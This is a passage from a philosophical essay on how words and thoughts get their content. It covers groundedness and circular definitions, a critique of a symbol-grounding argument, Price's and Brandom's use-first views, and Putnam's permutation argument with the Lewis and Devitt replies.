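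The corresponding paradox is about a sentence G that refers to all the grounded sentences of its language and to nothing else that refers. If G is grounded, it refers to itself, so there is an endless path from G back to itself, and G is ungrounded. If G is ungrounded, an endless path starts from it, and the next step on that path is a grounded sentence. But no endless path starts from a grounded sentence, so there can't be a sentence like G. This is awkward for a theorist who wants to say that every grounded sentence gets its content from the base, since that claim seems to be a sentence like G.

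She can avoid the paradox by saying of every sentence that if it is grounded, it gets its content from the base. Her claim is then about itself. Bolander proves that any theory must be about itself if it is part of its own subject matter and makes a statement about everything in that subject matter. By the endless-path test, then, a fully general theory of content is always ungrounded. But a general rule in a grammar of English written in English is also ungrounded by this test, and its truth doesn't depend on itself. Likewise, the truth of "All content depends on causes" depends on how words and thoughts get their content, not on itself.

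### Can a circular definition be a good one?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Revision Theory of Truth*, approaches like Kripke's have become the new orthodoxy about languages that contain their own truth predicates. A main rival is the revision theory, which Herzberger and Anil Gupta conceived independently and first published in 1982. In their book *The Revision Theory of Truth* (2014, first published in 1993), Gupta and Belnap hold that truth is a circular concept and that circular definitions can be legitimate. Orilia and Varzi's *Truth and Circular Definitions* attributes to the book the broader thesis that many central concepts are circular, so a standard theory of definition can't fully account for them.

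The idea is to treat a circular definition as a rule for revising guesses. Suppose that the rules of a club contain this definition:

A person is a member if and only if she is Ann, or she is Beth and is a member, or she is Carol and is not a member.

To apply the definition we need to know who is a member, so we start with a guess and revise it. If we guess that nobody is a member, the definition makes Ann and Carol members. When we apply it again to that result, Ann stays in and Carol drops out, and at the next revision Carol is back in. If we first guess that everybody is a member, Ann and Beth stay in at every revision, while Carol keeps going out and in. So Ann ends up a member whatever we guess at first, Beth keeps the status we first gave her, and Carol's status changes at every revision.

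Truth behaves in the same way if we treat each instance of schema T as part of its definition. If the learner starts by guessing that nothing is true, she will count A, B and C as true by the third revision and will never change her mind about them. D keeps whatever value she first guesses, and E changes at every revision. Unlike Kripke's procedure, this one gives every sentence a value at every stage. It explains why "true" works well in ordinary cases and goes wrong with the liar.

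This is a good reply to anyone who rejects a theory of content just because a word reappears in its own definition. But the definition makes Ann a member by naming her, without relying on the idea of membership. For Beth, it offers only that she is a member if she is one. Price's example, the claim that reference is whatever "reference" refers to, has the same defect. A circular theory of content would therefore need a part that settles some questions of content without relying on content, as "she is Ann" does for membership.

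### What carries over to content

Bolander quotes two entries from Webster's 1828 dictionary. To regain is "to recover, as what has escaped or been lost", and to recover is "to regain; to get or obtain that which was lost". Someone who knows neither word can't learn the full meaning of either from these entries. A dictionary of the whole language has this problem with every word, because it defines each word using other words in the dictionary.

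Suppose the rule is that a word has meaning if every word in its definition has meaning. If we begin with no meaningful words, the rule never gives us any, so in the least fixed point no word means anything. There is another fixed point in which every word has meaning. The dictionary is compatible with both, just as the learner's instruction is compatible with the truth-teller being true or false. Ludwig Wittgenstein proposed to supply the dictionary with ostensive definitions, in which someone points to a banjo and says "banjo". Once some words have meaning, the rule can extend it to others. But pointing at a banjo is also pointing at an instrument, a piece of wood and something round. Something besides the pointing must make the word refer to banjos, and the dictionary can't supply it.

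Kripke's construction also depends on something outside the recursion. The learner can evaluate "Snow is white" at stage 0 because the words "snow" and "white" already have their meanings, and Kripke keeps the interpretation of every word except "true" fixed throughout. He regards a sentence as an attempt to make a statement, which can fail even when every word in it has a meaning, so he doesn't think that the truth-teller and the liar are meaningless. A sentence without a truth value is therefore different from a word without a referent. Kriener (2014), in *Groundedness, Its Logic and Metaphysics*, develops a general theory of groundedness that covers both Kripke's construction and the sets of ordinary set theory, but adds that the general concept doesn't account for the philosophical significance of groundedness. Similarly, the stages of Kripke's construction show how one truth depends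 on another, but they don't explain how words come to be about anything.

If something other than recursion explains how the base vocabulary refers, recursion can extend that explanation to the theory's own semantic terms. Suppose a reductive theorist has found a relation that fixes the reference of words like "horse" and "snow". She can then introduce "refers" and "true" in stages. The sentence "'Horse' refers to horses" gets its truth value from the base, and claims about that sentence get theirs at later stages. Her theory can therefore apply to its own semantic words without creating a new problem, except with sentences like the liar.

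Primitivists can use the same method, with the unexplained contents of thoughts as their base. Reductionists and primitivists can therefore both use the recursive view to cover more sentences, so it is not much of a rival to either position.

The constitutive view fares worse. If Boghossian's objection to Wright is right, the judgements have no base, so none of them has any content in the least fixed point. A theorist could answer that some larger fixed point gives the correct contents. But swapping Neil's horse and cow thoughts yields another fixed point, and she must explain why hers is correct. The sentence F offers a little hope, because it can be true and can't be false, although it has no base. Content would be like F if the constraints on it allowed just one assignment, but the example of London and Sydney suggests that requiring a speaker's sentences to come out true isn't strict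 enough.

### Can a symbol system define which of its symbols are grounded?

Liu (2025), in *A Unified Formal Theory on the Logical Limits of Symbol Grounding*, argues for a stronger conclusion about systems without a base. Liu describes a language by a set of symbols, a function that gives the symbols in each symbol's definition, and a set G of symbols that are grounded directly, with no definition. In a purely symbolic system, G is empty. Let C(s) contain the symbol s, the symbols in its definition, the symbols in their definitions, and so on. Then:

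s is groundable if and only if at least one member of C(s) is in G.

This is a weak condition. If "lost" is in G, then "regain" is groundable, even if every other word in its definition is meaningless. The definition "A glorp is a lost snark" would make "glorp" groundable too. By contrast, under Bolander's endless-path test, a word is ungrounded if even one path from it goes on for ever.

Liu claims that no purely symbolic system containing ordinary arithmetic can consistently and completely determine which of its sentences are groundable. The proof imitates Tarski's. If the system has a predicate "groundable", Gödel's method yields a sentence P for which this holds:

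P if and only if P is not groundable.

If P is groundable, the system can prove that P is false, which Liu regards as impossible for a groundable sentence. If P is not groundable, the system can prove P, and Liu objects that a consistent system "should not prove sentences that are, by its own definitions, meaningless". So both assumptions seem to fail.

But the predicate is easy to define. A symbol is groundable if and only if some finite list starts with it and ends with a member of G, and each symbol after the first appears in the definition of the one before. If a computer can look up the definitions and recognise the members of G, arithmetic can express this condition by coding each list as a number. Liu's own appendix gives a definition of this kind. In a purely symbolic system, G is empty, so nothing is groundable and any predicate that is false of everything defines groundability.

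In that case P is not groundable, so P is true, and the system can prove it. This isn't a contradiction, because the system proves P without proving its negation. Liu's conclusion therefore depends on a further premise, that the system should prove only groundable sentences. A purely symbolic system has no groundable sentences, so under this premise it should not prove even that 1 + 1 = 2, although Liu assumes that it contains arithmetic. Tarski's proof needs no such premise, because schema T connects a sentence's truth with what the sentence says, and nothing similar connects its groundability with what it says.

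Liu then argues that no finite, non-empty G is enough either, because the system will always prove some sentence that G can't ground. The proof assumes that a consistent system can't refute a groundable sentence. But a groundable sentence can be false. "2 + 2 = 5" may consist entirely of grounded symbols, and arithmetic refutes it. If "not" is in G and a sentence's definition includes the symbols it contains, then P is groundable because it contains "not". P is therefore false, and the system can refute it without contradicting itself. Liu also concludes that no fixed algorithm could govern how a system acquires new meanings, but that argument applies the one about finite G to a larger system, so it fails for the same reason.

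Liu also argues from a rule that requires the system to connect every ungrounded sentence it has proved to some symbol in G. If the system applies the rule to P, P becomes groundable and therefore false, although the system had proved it. But the rule has changed the definitions that P was about, so there is no contradiction, just as there is none when a clerk records that a file has no label and then labels it.

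The result would still fail under a stricter definition, on which a symbol is grounded only if it is in G or every symbol in its definition is grounded. As long as definitions are finite, we can still show that a symbol is grounded by giving a finite list in which each symbol is either in G or has a definition that uses only symbols earlier on the list. Arithmetic can express this as well.

A result of this kind does hold for Kripke's groundedness. Take any sentence of arithmetic and join it by "or" to the truth-teller. If the arithmetical sentence is true, the compound is true and therefore grounded. If it is false, the compound has no value in the least fixed point. So a formula of arithmetic that picked out the grounded sentences would also pick out the truths of arithmetic, and Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic does that. The dictionary is different because finite lists settle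 every case, whereas a sentence about every number can depend on infinitely many others. The result limits what we can state in a language about which of its sentences have truth values, but it doesn't limit whether its words refer to anything.

Liu is right that nothing is groundable when G is empty, but this follows directly from the definition and doesn't require Gödel. The definition also doesn't specify how a symbol gets into G, which a theory of content would have to explain first. Liu postulates that the symbols in G are directly grounded and suggests that they come from experience.

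## The use-first view: explaining talk of content without assuming it

Reductive and primitivist theorists both take "refers" to name a relation, but disagree about whether that relation can be explained. Use-first theorists instead ask why natural creatures talk about meaning and reference at all, and what this talk does for them.

An anthropologist could ask the same about the word "good". She might find that it helps people agree on what to do together, without having to decide what kind of property goodness is. Huw Price, a leading advocate of the view, thinks the method also works for "true" and "refers". If he is right, nobody needs to find the relation R that the reductive theorists struggled to identify.

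### Deflationism about truth and reference

Deflationists, who hold that calling a sentence true is just a way of asserting it, supply part of the answer. The word "true" is useful mainly because people can apply it to sentences they can't repeat. Suppose Ann trusts Neil's doctor but doesn't know what the doctor told him. She can say "Everything the doctor told Neil is true". Without "true" she would need an endless list: if the doctor told Neil that he has gout, then he has gout; if the doctor told Neil that wine is bad for him, then wine is bad for him; and so on. "True" condenses the list into one sentence, and people can use it this way as long as they accept the instances of schema T.

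Deflationists treat reference similarly. "'Horse' refers to horses" and "'London' refers to London" are instances of a pattern that English speakers accept, and on this view there is nothing more to discover about reference. Field compared such lists to a table of valences. A deflationist can reply that valence explains how elements combine, whereas reference doesn't explain anything. Field himself was defending a deflationary view by 1994.

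Truth seems to explain why people succeed, since those who have true beliefs about where the water is tend to find it. Deflationists reply that each case has an explanation that doesn't mention truth. Neil believes that there is wine in the cupboard, and there is, so he finds some when he looks there. We need "true" only to generalize across such cases. This seems right about truth, but the explanation still mentions what Neil believes, which is a matter of content. A use-first theorist therefore also has to account for "believes that" and "says that", and deflationism about "true" and "refers" doesn't do this for her.

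### Object naturalism and subject naturalism

Price's case for starting with use rests on a contrast between two kinds of naturalism, which Shapiro (2022) sets out in *Price's Subject Naturalism and Liberal Naturalism*. Object naturalists hold that the only facts are the kind that natural science recognises. They then face what Price calls placement problems, because they have to say where any facts about values, numbers and meanings belong in the world that scientists describe. They can try to identify these facts with something physical or biological, as Fodor hoped to do with aboutness, or conclude that they are illusions.

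Subject naturalists start from the scientific view that people are natural creatures, and investigate what such creatures do with words. Price argues that this investigation should come first, because object naturalists assume that a word like "good" stands for a property, which they then look for in nature. If "stands for" names a natural relation, the property must presumably be natural too. A deflationist rejects this inference, because for her "'Good' refers to goodness" is just another instance of the pattern and gives no clue to what goodness is like. Price adds that words may do different jobs. If talk of goodness helps people to agree on what to do, and talk of electrons helps them to predict events, we have no reason to expect goodness to be among the things that physicists describe.

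Shapiro points out that this doesn't refute every object naturalist. Someone might think everything is natural for reasons that have nothing to do with language, as Price has since acknowledged.

Price thinks the object naturalist's method fails altogether for semantic words, and he defends this claim against two critics in *Representationalism Revisited* (2014). An object naturalist who asks what "good" refers to is using "refers" to investigate something else, but if she asks what "refers" refers to, she has to rely on the relation she is looking for.

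### Silence and denial

Boghossian argued that people who deny that content exists contradict themselves. Price accepts that a theorist can't coherently deny that semantic words refer, but he doesn't deny that they do. In his 2004 paper "Naturalism Without Representationalism", he distinguishes denying that a word refers from saying nothing, as a theorist, about whether it does.

A physiologist who studies laughter can describe the muscles, the breathing and the company in which people laugh without calling any joke funny. She can still call a joke funny in conversation without contradicting her published work. Price can likewise agree, as an ordinary user of English, that "refers" refers to reference, but he does not rely on that sentence when he explains how people use the word.

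Price also needs to keep his explanations from turning into claims about what people are saying. A 1999 lecture reprinted in *On the Road with Rorty, Davidson, and Ramberg* (Price 2026) shows how. People learn to say "That's red" when a certain state occurs in their visual systems, and a subjectivist infers that the sentence reports this state. Price instead puts the state into a use-condition, a description of what typically or properly goes on in a speaker when she says the sentence. If she says it of a tomato, she is talking about the tomato. Similarly, a use-condition for "'Horse' refers to horses" might be that people are ready to say it whenever they are ready to use "horse" themselves, but they would not be saying anything about their own readiness.

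A theorist could know exactly when people call things good and still think that nothing is good. Shapiro raises this problem for an interpretation of Price on which describing the proper use of moral words is enough to vindicate them. The problem also arises for "refers", since an error theorist about content could accept every use-condition and maintain that all claims about reference are false. Price's better defence is that the error theorist has lost her main reason for thinking these claims false. That reason may be that nobody has found a natural relation for them to describe, but this is not evidence against them if people never used "refers" to pick out such a relation.

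Silence is a consistent policy, then, but it depends on a complete explanation that uses no semantic words. A physiologist can describe laughter without using the word "funny", but it is less obvious that anyone can describe speech without using the words "says that".

### What the word "true" might be for

Price's most detailed attempt concerns truth. Knowles (2026), in *Pragmatism, Truth, and Naturalism*, retells his story of the Mo'ans, or "merely opinionated asserters". Mo'ans criticise a speaker who is insincere or who lacks good reasons by her own standards. But if two of them meet both norms, they treat a difference of opinion as we treat a difference over ice cream, and leave it unresolved. We usually don't. If one person thinks that NATO has threatened Russia's legitimate sphere of influence and another thinks it has not, each takes the other to be mistaken, however good the other's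 reasons. Price concludes that we follow a norm of truth as well as norms of sincerity and justification. This norm leads us to argue, which he thinks improves our opinions.

This story goes beyond the deflationist's account of "true" as a device for endorsing claims, but it doesn't require truth to be a relation between sentences and the world. Price (2026) compares the story to Edward Craig's work on knowledge, which imagines a community without the concept of knowledge and asks what need the concept would meet. Bernard Williams admired this method but declined to apply it to truth, citing Davidson's view that truth is too basic a concept to define.

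Richard Rorty, a pragmatist who doubted that truth was a goal of inquiry, first suggested to Price that we find fault with other people's opinions only when we need to cooperate with them. Price answered that philosophers argue fiercely about questions with no bearing on cooperation. Rorty then said that the Mo'ans make no sense, because justification is social from the start. Price took this as support for his point that we could hardly recognise our own practice without the norm.

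The story is plausible, but it assumes that the Mo'ans' thoughts and words already have content. They have opinions and give reasons, and two people disagree only if one accepts what the other rejects. Price has explained why creatures who already make claims would want to call some of them false, but not what makes their noises claims.

### Brandom's rules of inference

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Robert Brandom compares a person who says "That's red" with a parrot that has learned to squawk the same words at red things. Both respond to the colour, but the person also takes on commitments. She must accept that the thing is coloured, she may not add that it is green all over, and others may ask for her reasons. Brandom thinks a sentence gets its content from rules about what entitles people to assert it and what asserting it commits them to. This view is called inferentialism because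 the rules concern which claims follow from which. Speakers keep score by tracking one another's commitments and entitlements.

The use-first view explains reference at a late stage, and does so through anaphora, the dependence of one word on another. In "Leibniz was a philosopher, and he also built a calculating machine", the word "he" depends on "Leibniz". Brandom thinks that "refers" is a device for making new pronouns. "The one referred to as 'Leibniz'" works like a "he" with a label showing which earlier word it depends on. The labels are useful when a plain pronoun would be ambiguous, or when a speaker doubts someone else's description. If Ann calls a stranger "the man with the martini" and Neil knows that the glass holds water, he can still talk about "the one Ann referred to as 'the man with the martini'". On this account, "'Leibniz' refers to Leibniz" amounts to "Leibniz is Leibniz",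 and the only relation involved is between words.

*The Anaphoric Theory of Reference and Objections Against It* (2015) discusses three objections by Arvid Båve. One concerns how Brandom distinguishes his pronoun-like phrases from ordinary descriptions. His test is whether putting one phrase inside another of the same kind changes what we are talking about. With "the one referred to as 'the one referred to as "Leibniz"'", we are still talking about Leibniz, whereas the teacher of Leibniz's teacher is not Leibniz's teacher. Båve argues that this test is inadequate. Another question is what a pronoun inherits from the word it depends on. The natural answer is its reference, but Brandom can't give that answer. He says instead that it inherits a role in inference, so that anyone entitled to say "Leibniz was a philosopher" is entitled to go on to say "He was a philosopher".

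Brandom explains words such as "of" and "about" in terms of scorekeeping. When Neil takes a currawong for a magpie, Ann can say "Neil believes of that currawong that it is a magpie". She vouches for the word "currawong" and attributes "magpie" to Neil. Talk of what a belief is about therefore helps people separate the commitments they accept from those they only attribute to others.

This device also faces a difficulty that Brandom recognised and Whiting sets out in *Meaning holism and De Re Ascription*. What a claim commits someone to depends on what else she accepts. If Neil thinks that magpies steal jewellery and Ann doesn't, then "There's a magpie on the sill" commits him, but not her, to there being a thief on the sill. If content consists in such commitments, they seem to mean different things by the same words. Brandom replies that people can communicate without sharing contents, provided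 that each hearer can work out what the speaker's claims imply when combined with the hearer's own beliefs. But to do this, the hearer must already know which claim the speaker has made, and it is hard to see how she could identify it except by its content.

### Expressive bootstrapping

In *Between Saying and Doing* (2008), Brandom gives a general reason to expect that such explanations are possible. A theorist who can't translate one vocabulary into another may still be able to use the second to describe what people must do to be able to use the first. Brandom calls this expressive bootstrapping when the second vocabulary is weaker than the first.

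His model comes from the theory of automata, the mathematics of simple machines. A context-free grammar is a set of rules, each of which replaces a single symbol with a string of symbols. The rules S → aSb and S → ab, for example, generate ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. But no context-free grammar generates exactly the strings abc, aabbcc, aaabbbccc and so on, with equal numbers of all three letters. A machine with two stacks of counters can pick these strings out by reading from left to right and following four instructions:

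1. For each a, put a counter on the first stack.
2. For each b, move a counter from the first stack to the second.
3. For each c, take a counter off the second stack.
4. Accept the string if both stacks are empty at the end. Reject it if a letter comes out of order or there is no counter to move.

Given aabbcc, the two-stack machine puts two counters on one stack, moves both to the other, removes both and accepts. Given aabbc, it ends with a counter left over and rejects. Two-stack machines can compute anything a computer can. Yet the instructions for each machine are a finite text in a fixed format, such as "in state 1, on reading a, add a counter to stack 1 and stay in state 1", and a context-free grammar can generate every text in that format. So a context-free grammar can generate the instructions for a machine that recognises languages no context-free grammar can generate.

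This refutes the view that a vocabulary can never explain one stronger than itself. It helps less with content, because the grammar generates the instructions only as strings of letters. A string becomes an instruction when an engineer reads it or a machine runs it. The theorist of content cannot appeal to an engineer, since she has to explain what makes people's marks and noises more than strings.

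Another of Brandom's examples, closer to ordinary speech, is "I", "here" and "now", which nobody can translate into words that don't depend on who is speaking, where or when. A shopper may know that someone is leaving a trail of sugar without realising "It's me". But we can state the rule for "I" without using it: a speaker who wants to assert something of that very speaker may use "I". The bootstrapping works, but we state the rule in terms of wanting to assert something, so we explain one kind of contentful talk by assuming another.

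### Do the rules presuppose content?

To explain content as a whole, Brandom uses words like "correct", "committed" and "entitled". He thinks that people create the rules by treating one another's behaviour as correct or incorrect, and that they can do this before they have any words for the rules. For example, he imagines a group that beats with sticks anyone who enters a certain hut without showing a leaf from a particular tree.

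Gideon Rosen and Anandi Hattiangadi object that the attitudes behind such treatment already need content. For a beating to be a punishment, something must make it a response to the missing leaf. If the beaters think that the visitor has broken a rule, their thought has a content that Brandom hasn't explained. If they are merely disposed to beat visitors without leaves, Brandom faces the problem of error again. They will sometimes overlook a leaf and beat someone who was showing one, and nothing in their dispositions makes this beating a mistake.

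Brandom answers that the beating can itself be correct or incorrect, by rules that rest on further attitudes, which are correct or incorrect in turn. He calls this "norms all the way down". He never meant to reduce the rules to facts that can be stated without words like "correct", so he doesn't think this regress has to end. He also insists that the attitudes are practical, more like knowing how to dance than judging that a step is wrong.

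Brandom's rules, unlike Robert Williams's facts about what is reasonable, depend on people's attitudes, so he needs attitudes that can get things wrong without having content. A dog's growl at a puppy that bites too hard might be one. The older dog has no opinion about rules of play, but it seems to treat the bite as improper. A sceptic will say that the dog just dislikes the bite, and it is hard to see what in its behaviour would show who is right. Nobody has shown clearly that there are any attitudes of the kind Brandom needs.

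### Shapiro's objection

Shapiro doubts that Price can do without content either. Subject naturalists study the English words "good" and "refers", and Shapiro argues that these words matter because English speakers use them to say that something is good, or that one thing refers to another. A philosopher who wants to understand talk of reference must therefore pick out the words by what people say with them. This requires the theorist to use "says that", though not to assign the words referents or truth conditions. Price himself gives no reason to expect that natural scientists can do without such expressions or explain them in scientific terms.

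Price might identify expressions like "refers to" by their role. "Refers to" could be whatever expression people put in the gap when they accept every sentence like "'Horse' ___ horses" and "'London' ___ London". A linguist could look for an expression with the same role in another language. But accepting a sentence is an attitude towards its content. Byrne made the same point about the sentences that Davidson's interpreter takes people to hold true. If "accept" means only "be disposed to utter", the theorist must separate sincere remarks from jokes, quotations and slips without mentioning what the speaker believes.

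Shapiro's remedy is to let subject naturalists use "says that" and "believes that" freely. They would still study people from outside, as natural creatures, and could explain moral talk without claiming that any moral judgement is true. John McDowell thinks this is not enough, because he holds that nobody can understand what makes moral thought contentful without taking part in it, but Shapiro considers this requirement unnecessary.

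The relaxed policy seems good for moral talk, since a theorist can know what people say about goodness without having a theory of goodness. It explains less when applied to content itself. The theorist can show why people who already say things to one another would find "true" and "refers" useful, but she takes for granted that they say things.

### The use-first theorist's own sentences

The theorist also has a purpose in claiming that people use "refers" to keep track of one another's words. She can apply her account to this claim by explaining why people do science and what they use words like "purpose" for. This creates no contradiction and leaves no part of her language outside the account. In the 1999 lecture, Price argued that everyone theorises from inside language, so the theorist is at no disadvantage in doing so.

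A critic will ask what makes her sentence about purposes rather than something similar. As a speaker of English, she can reply that "purpose" refers to purposes. As a theorist, she thinks no answer to the question would explain anything. Whether she is entitled to think this depends on whether content explains anything. Devitt's best reason for believing in content was that it explains what people do, and if Shapiro is right, use-first theorists also rely on content to explain what people do. In that case, she uses a notion of content that she hasn't explained, and her own sentences have content in that sense. She can still do without truth and reference as explanatory relations, but she is close to being a primitivist about content.

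A further criticism of Price, made by Paul Showler in 2021, is that people might stop following the norm of truth once they knew Price's explanation of it. Someone who already doubts that there are political truths might stop arguing about politics if she learned that only a natural tendency made her argue. Price had already answered that people could no more stop caring about truth than lose interest in food or sex. He added that if the explanation did unsettle them, this would be a reason to keep it quiet, not to think it false.

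Knowles sides with Showler and presents Price with a dilemma about the norm's function. The function might have nothing to do with finding out about the world. Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier, for instance, think that people evolved to argue mainly to persuade others. Learning this could weaken anyone's faith in argument as a way of getting things right. Or the function might be to keep people in touch with their surroundings. Learning this would not undermine the norm, but talk about the natural world would then be genuine inquiry and talk of values or meanings would be second-rate, which is the division Price set out to avoid.

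The first half of the dilemma seems weaker than Knowles allows. Arguing could have spread because it won people allies and still be a good way to expose mistakes, so its origin alone is no reason to give it up. But this reply relies on the idea of a mistake, so Price has to say what a mistake is in ethics or semantics. He can do so from within each subject, for example by saying that it is a mistake to think "horse" refers to cows. Knowles's objection would then have force only for someone who wants a single standard for all subjects.

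Knowles concludes that pragmatists must choose between a strict naturalism that may be incoherent and a looser one that is less thoroughly naturalistic. Joshua Gert has recently defended a strict version that avoids unexplained norms, and Knowles leaves open whether it can succeed. Shapiro and David Macarthur have chosen the looser kind.

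## Must the content-fixing relation be described, or need it only hold?

Price gives up the search for a relation R that connects words with what they refer to. Anyone who continues the search has to deal with Putnam's objection that describing the relation only adds more words. Putnam presented the argument behind this objection to the American Philosophical Association in December 1976.

Putnam (1977), in *Realism and Reason*, attacked what he called metaphysical realism, the view that words correspond to parts of a world that doesn't depend on how anyone describes it. On this view, a theory could pass every test people might ever apply to it and still be false. Putnam argued that this is incoherent, because nothing picks out the correspondence the realists have in mind.

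### A world of three objects

The easiest version to follow is one Putnam published later, which Button (2013) calls the permutation argument in *The Limits of Realism*. Imagine a world containing only a horse, a cow and a tree. Its language has two names, "Bess" and "Clover", and two predicates, "is a horse" and "is an animal". An interpretation assigns an object to each name and a set of objects to each predicate.

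Now permute the objects, so that the cow takes the place of the horse, the tree takes the place of the cow, and the horse takes the place of the tree. Change what every word stands for to match:

| Word | Intended interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Bess" | the horse | the cow |
| "Clover" | the cow | the tree |
| "is a horse" | the horse | the cow |
| "is an animal" | the horse and the cow | the cow and the tree |

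"Bess is a horse" is true on both the intended interpretation and the permuted one, where "Bess" refers to the cow and "is a horse" applies to the cow. "Clover is an animal" is also true on both. "Clover is a horse" is false on both, since on the permuted interpretation "Clover" refers to the tree and "is a horse" applies only to the cow. "Something is not an animal" is true on both, because of the tree on the intended interpretation and the horse on the permuted one.

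The same holds for every sentence of the language. A name's new referent belongs to a predicate's new set exactly when the old referent belonged to the old set, so simple sentences keep their truth values. The truth value of a sentence built with "not" or "and" depends only on the truth values of its parts. "Every" and "something" still range over the same three objects. There are five ways to rearrange three objects, and each gives a different interpretation with the same true sentences. So even a complete list of the true sentences would not settle what "Bess" refers to.

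### Why an ideal theory could not be false

Putnam's 1976 version uses a theorem of logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Model-Theoretic Argument and the Completeness Theorem*, Kurt Gödel proved in 1930 that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic has a model, which is a collection of objects with an interpretation that makes all the sentences true. Putnam supposes that the world contains infinitely many things and that an ideal theory implies this. The theory then has a model with as many objects as the world has. If we pair each object in the model with one piece of the world, and let the theory's words stand for the matching pieces, the theory is true of the world.

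Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, points out that this takes very little logic, and that the theory needn't be ideal. Suppose someone in the three-object world believes that Clover is a horse and that Bess is not an animal. Both beliefs are false on the intended interpretation, but true if "Clover" refers to the horse and "Bess" to the tree. Only a theory that contradicts itself, or that requires more than three objects, cannot be made true in this way.

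If an interpretation is correct whenever it makes a speaker's theory true, then almost nobody's theory is false. A realist will say that an interpretation that makes a false theory true is not the intended one, and Putnam asks what makes an interpretation intended.

Button stresses that Putnam treated the conclusion that words have no definite reference as absurd and used it against realism. Putnam instead recommended Michael Dummett's idea that to understand a sentence is to know what would verify it. "'Cow' refers to cows" is then a tautology, and there is no relation to pick out. Putnam added that the theorist must treat her own sentences about verification the same way. If she explained them by correspondence, even with her own sensations, the problem would return. His alternative therefore has to apply to itself, and it faces Berlin's objection that understanding comes before verification.

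### "Just more theory"

A causal theorist has an obvious answer. "Bess" refers to the horse because the horse, and not the cow, causes people to use the name. So she adds a sentence to the theory:

A name refers to whatever causes its use.

The language now contains "refers to" and "causes the use of". To interpret them, we count the two names as further objects, which the permutation maps to themselves. On the intended interpretation, "causes the use of" relates the horse to "Bess" and the cow to "Clover". On the permuted one, it relates the cow to "Bess" and the tree to "Clover". "Refers to" shifts in the same way, so it relates "Bess" to the cow. The new sentence is true on both interpretations, so adding it does not rule out either one.

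Putnam thought that any such addition would fail for the same reason. He pictured a realist trying to explain what "cow" refers to by holding up signs that read COW, then REFERS, then CAUSES. Putnam held that a theory of reference is just more theory, because how "causes" gets its reference is as much of a puzzle as how "cat" does.

### The reply of Lewis, Devitt and Heller

David Lewis, Michael Devitt and Mark Heller answer that the causal theorist was proposing a rule for interpretations, not an additional sentence. Under her rule, an interpretation is correct only if it assigns to each name the thing that causes its use. The permuted interpretation makes her sentence true, but it breaks her rule because it assigns the cow to "Bess", and the cow doesn't cause anyone to use "Bess". In the same way, a child can't get into a club for adults by finding an interpretation of "adult" on which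 "I am an adult" comes out true, because the club's rule is about age.

Putnam can ask what "causes" refers to in this reply. If the theorist says causes fix that too, he will accuse her of assuming what she has to prove. If she says something else, he will ask about the new words. Lewis grants that she can't win a debate under these rules, but thinks her account may still be correct, and that the words she states it in may have definite reference because of the very constraint it describes. Price reports that Heller compares this with the view that a belief can be justified because it comes from a reliable source, even if the believer doesn't know the source is reliable.

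Putnam accused the realists of begging the question, and Ernest Sosa has called the result an impasse. But Putnam's argument that realism is incoherent needs the premise that nothing constrains interpretation except the truth of the speaker's theory, and a realist can deny that premise without begging the question. She would beg the question only if she offered her causal theory as a proof that words have definite reference.

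Lewis thinks "just more theory" seems right for a deeper reason, which is that it fits a tempting but mistaken picture in which speakers settle by their own intentions what all their words refer to. The picture is modelled on the way people introduce new names. A detective who calls an unknown murderer "Jack the Ripper" decides that the name will refer to whoever committed certain crimes, but he relies on a description in words that already refer. Putnam wrote that "We interpret our languages or nothing does". If that were so, any constraint would owe its force to something that speakers say or think, and so would be part of their theory. Lewis takes the paradox to show that what people say and think can't settle by itself what all their words refer to.

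Putnam allowed that realists could escape his argument by claiming that the mind grasps things directly, through some supernatural means. Lewis asks why the word "intuits" should do any better than the word "causes" at fixing reference. Perhaps believers in direct grasp escape because they deny that speakers stipulate how reference works, but a causal theorist can deny that too.

### Many relations hold

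But it can't be enough that a relation holds. "Bess" also stands in a relation to the cow, since the permutation replaces the thing that causes the use of "Bess" with the cow. Many relations hold between words and things, and a theorist has to say why one of them is reference.

In *On Determining Reference*, Devitt (1997) contrasts reference with a rival relation he calls reference*. "Cat" refers to cats and, say, refers* to dogs. A causal theory can explain how the two relations differ, but not why anyone should care about reference rather than reference*. Devitt concedes that his earlier reply to Putnam left out this second explanation.

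Devitt answers that reference helps to explain what people do. A woman sees his cat Nana, thinks "I love that cat", and strokes her. Her thought is about cats, which helps to explain why she formed it when Nana was there and why she then stroked Nana and not Fido, the neighbour's dog. Her thought also refers* to dogs, but that explains neither. Someone who knew exactly how reference* was related to reference could work out from the thought's reference* what the woman would do, but only by first working out what the thought refers to. The explanation therefore still depends on reference, so Devitt has a good reason to single out reference rather than reference*.

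Putnam also argued against causal theories by defining "cat*" and "mat*" so that cats* are in fact cherries and mats* are trees, while "A cat is on a mat" and "A cat* is on a mat*" have the same truth value in every possible situation. He inferred that the two sentences describe the same event, so anything causally connected with a cat's being on a mat must be connected in the same way with a cat*'s being on a mat*. Devitt finds this hard to accept, but says it wouldn't matter if it were true, because the causal theory connects the word "cat" with cats, not with events such as a cat's being on a mat, and cats don't have the same effects as cherries.

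### Natural properties

Lewis could not rely on causes, because he thought causal theories of reference work only in some cases. He preferred to bring causes in through speakers' own descriptions, for instance when someone takes "beech" to refer to whatever trees cause her uses of the word. He acknowledged that this is just more theory, so he needed a constraint of a different kind.

Lewis adapted a constraint from G. H. Merrill that concerns the things words could refer to. Most classes of things are miscellaneous, but a few group together things that really are alike, and Lewis held that these natural classes are better candidates for being meant. Naturalness comes in degrees. Silver things form a more natural class than metal things, and metal things a more natural one than green things. Even an object made up of some coffee, some ink, a sparrow and a shoe is a possible referent, though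 a poor one. The most natural properties are those that physicists aim to discover, such as mass and charge. Other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of these have to be.

On this proposal, the correct interpretation is the one that best combines natural referents with making speakers' beliefs true. So "cat" can refer to cats, even though being a cat is far from a basic physical property, but not to a random collection. In the three-object world, the permuted interpretation makes "is an animal" apply to the cow and the tree, which have less in common than the horse and the cow. It is therefore worse than the intended interpretation, although both make the same sentences true. A theory can now also be false, because every interpretation that makes it true may require referents that are too unnatural.

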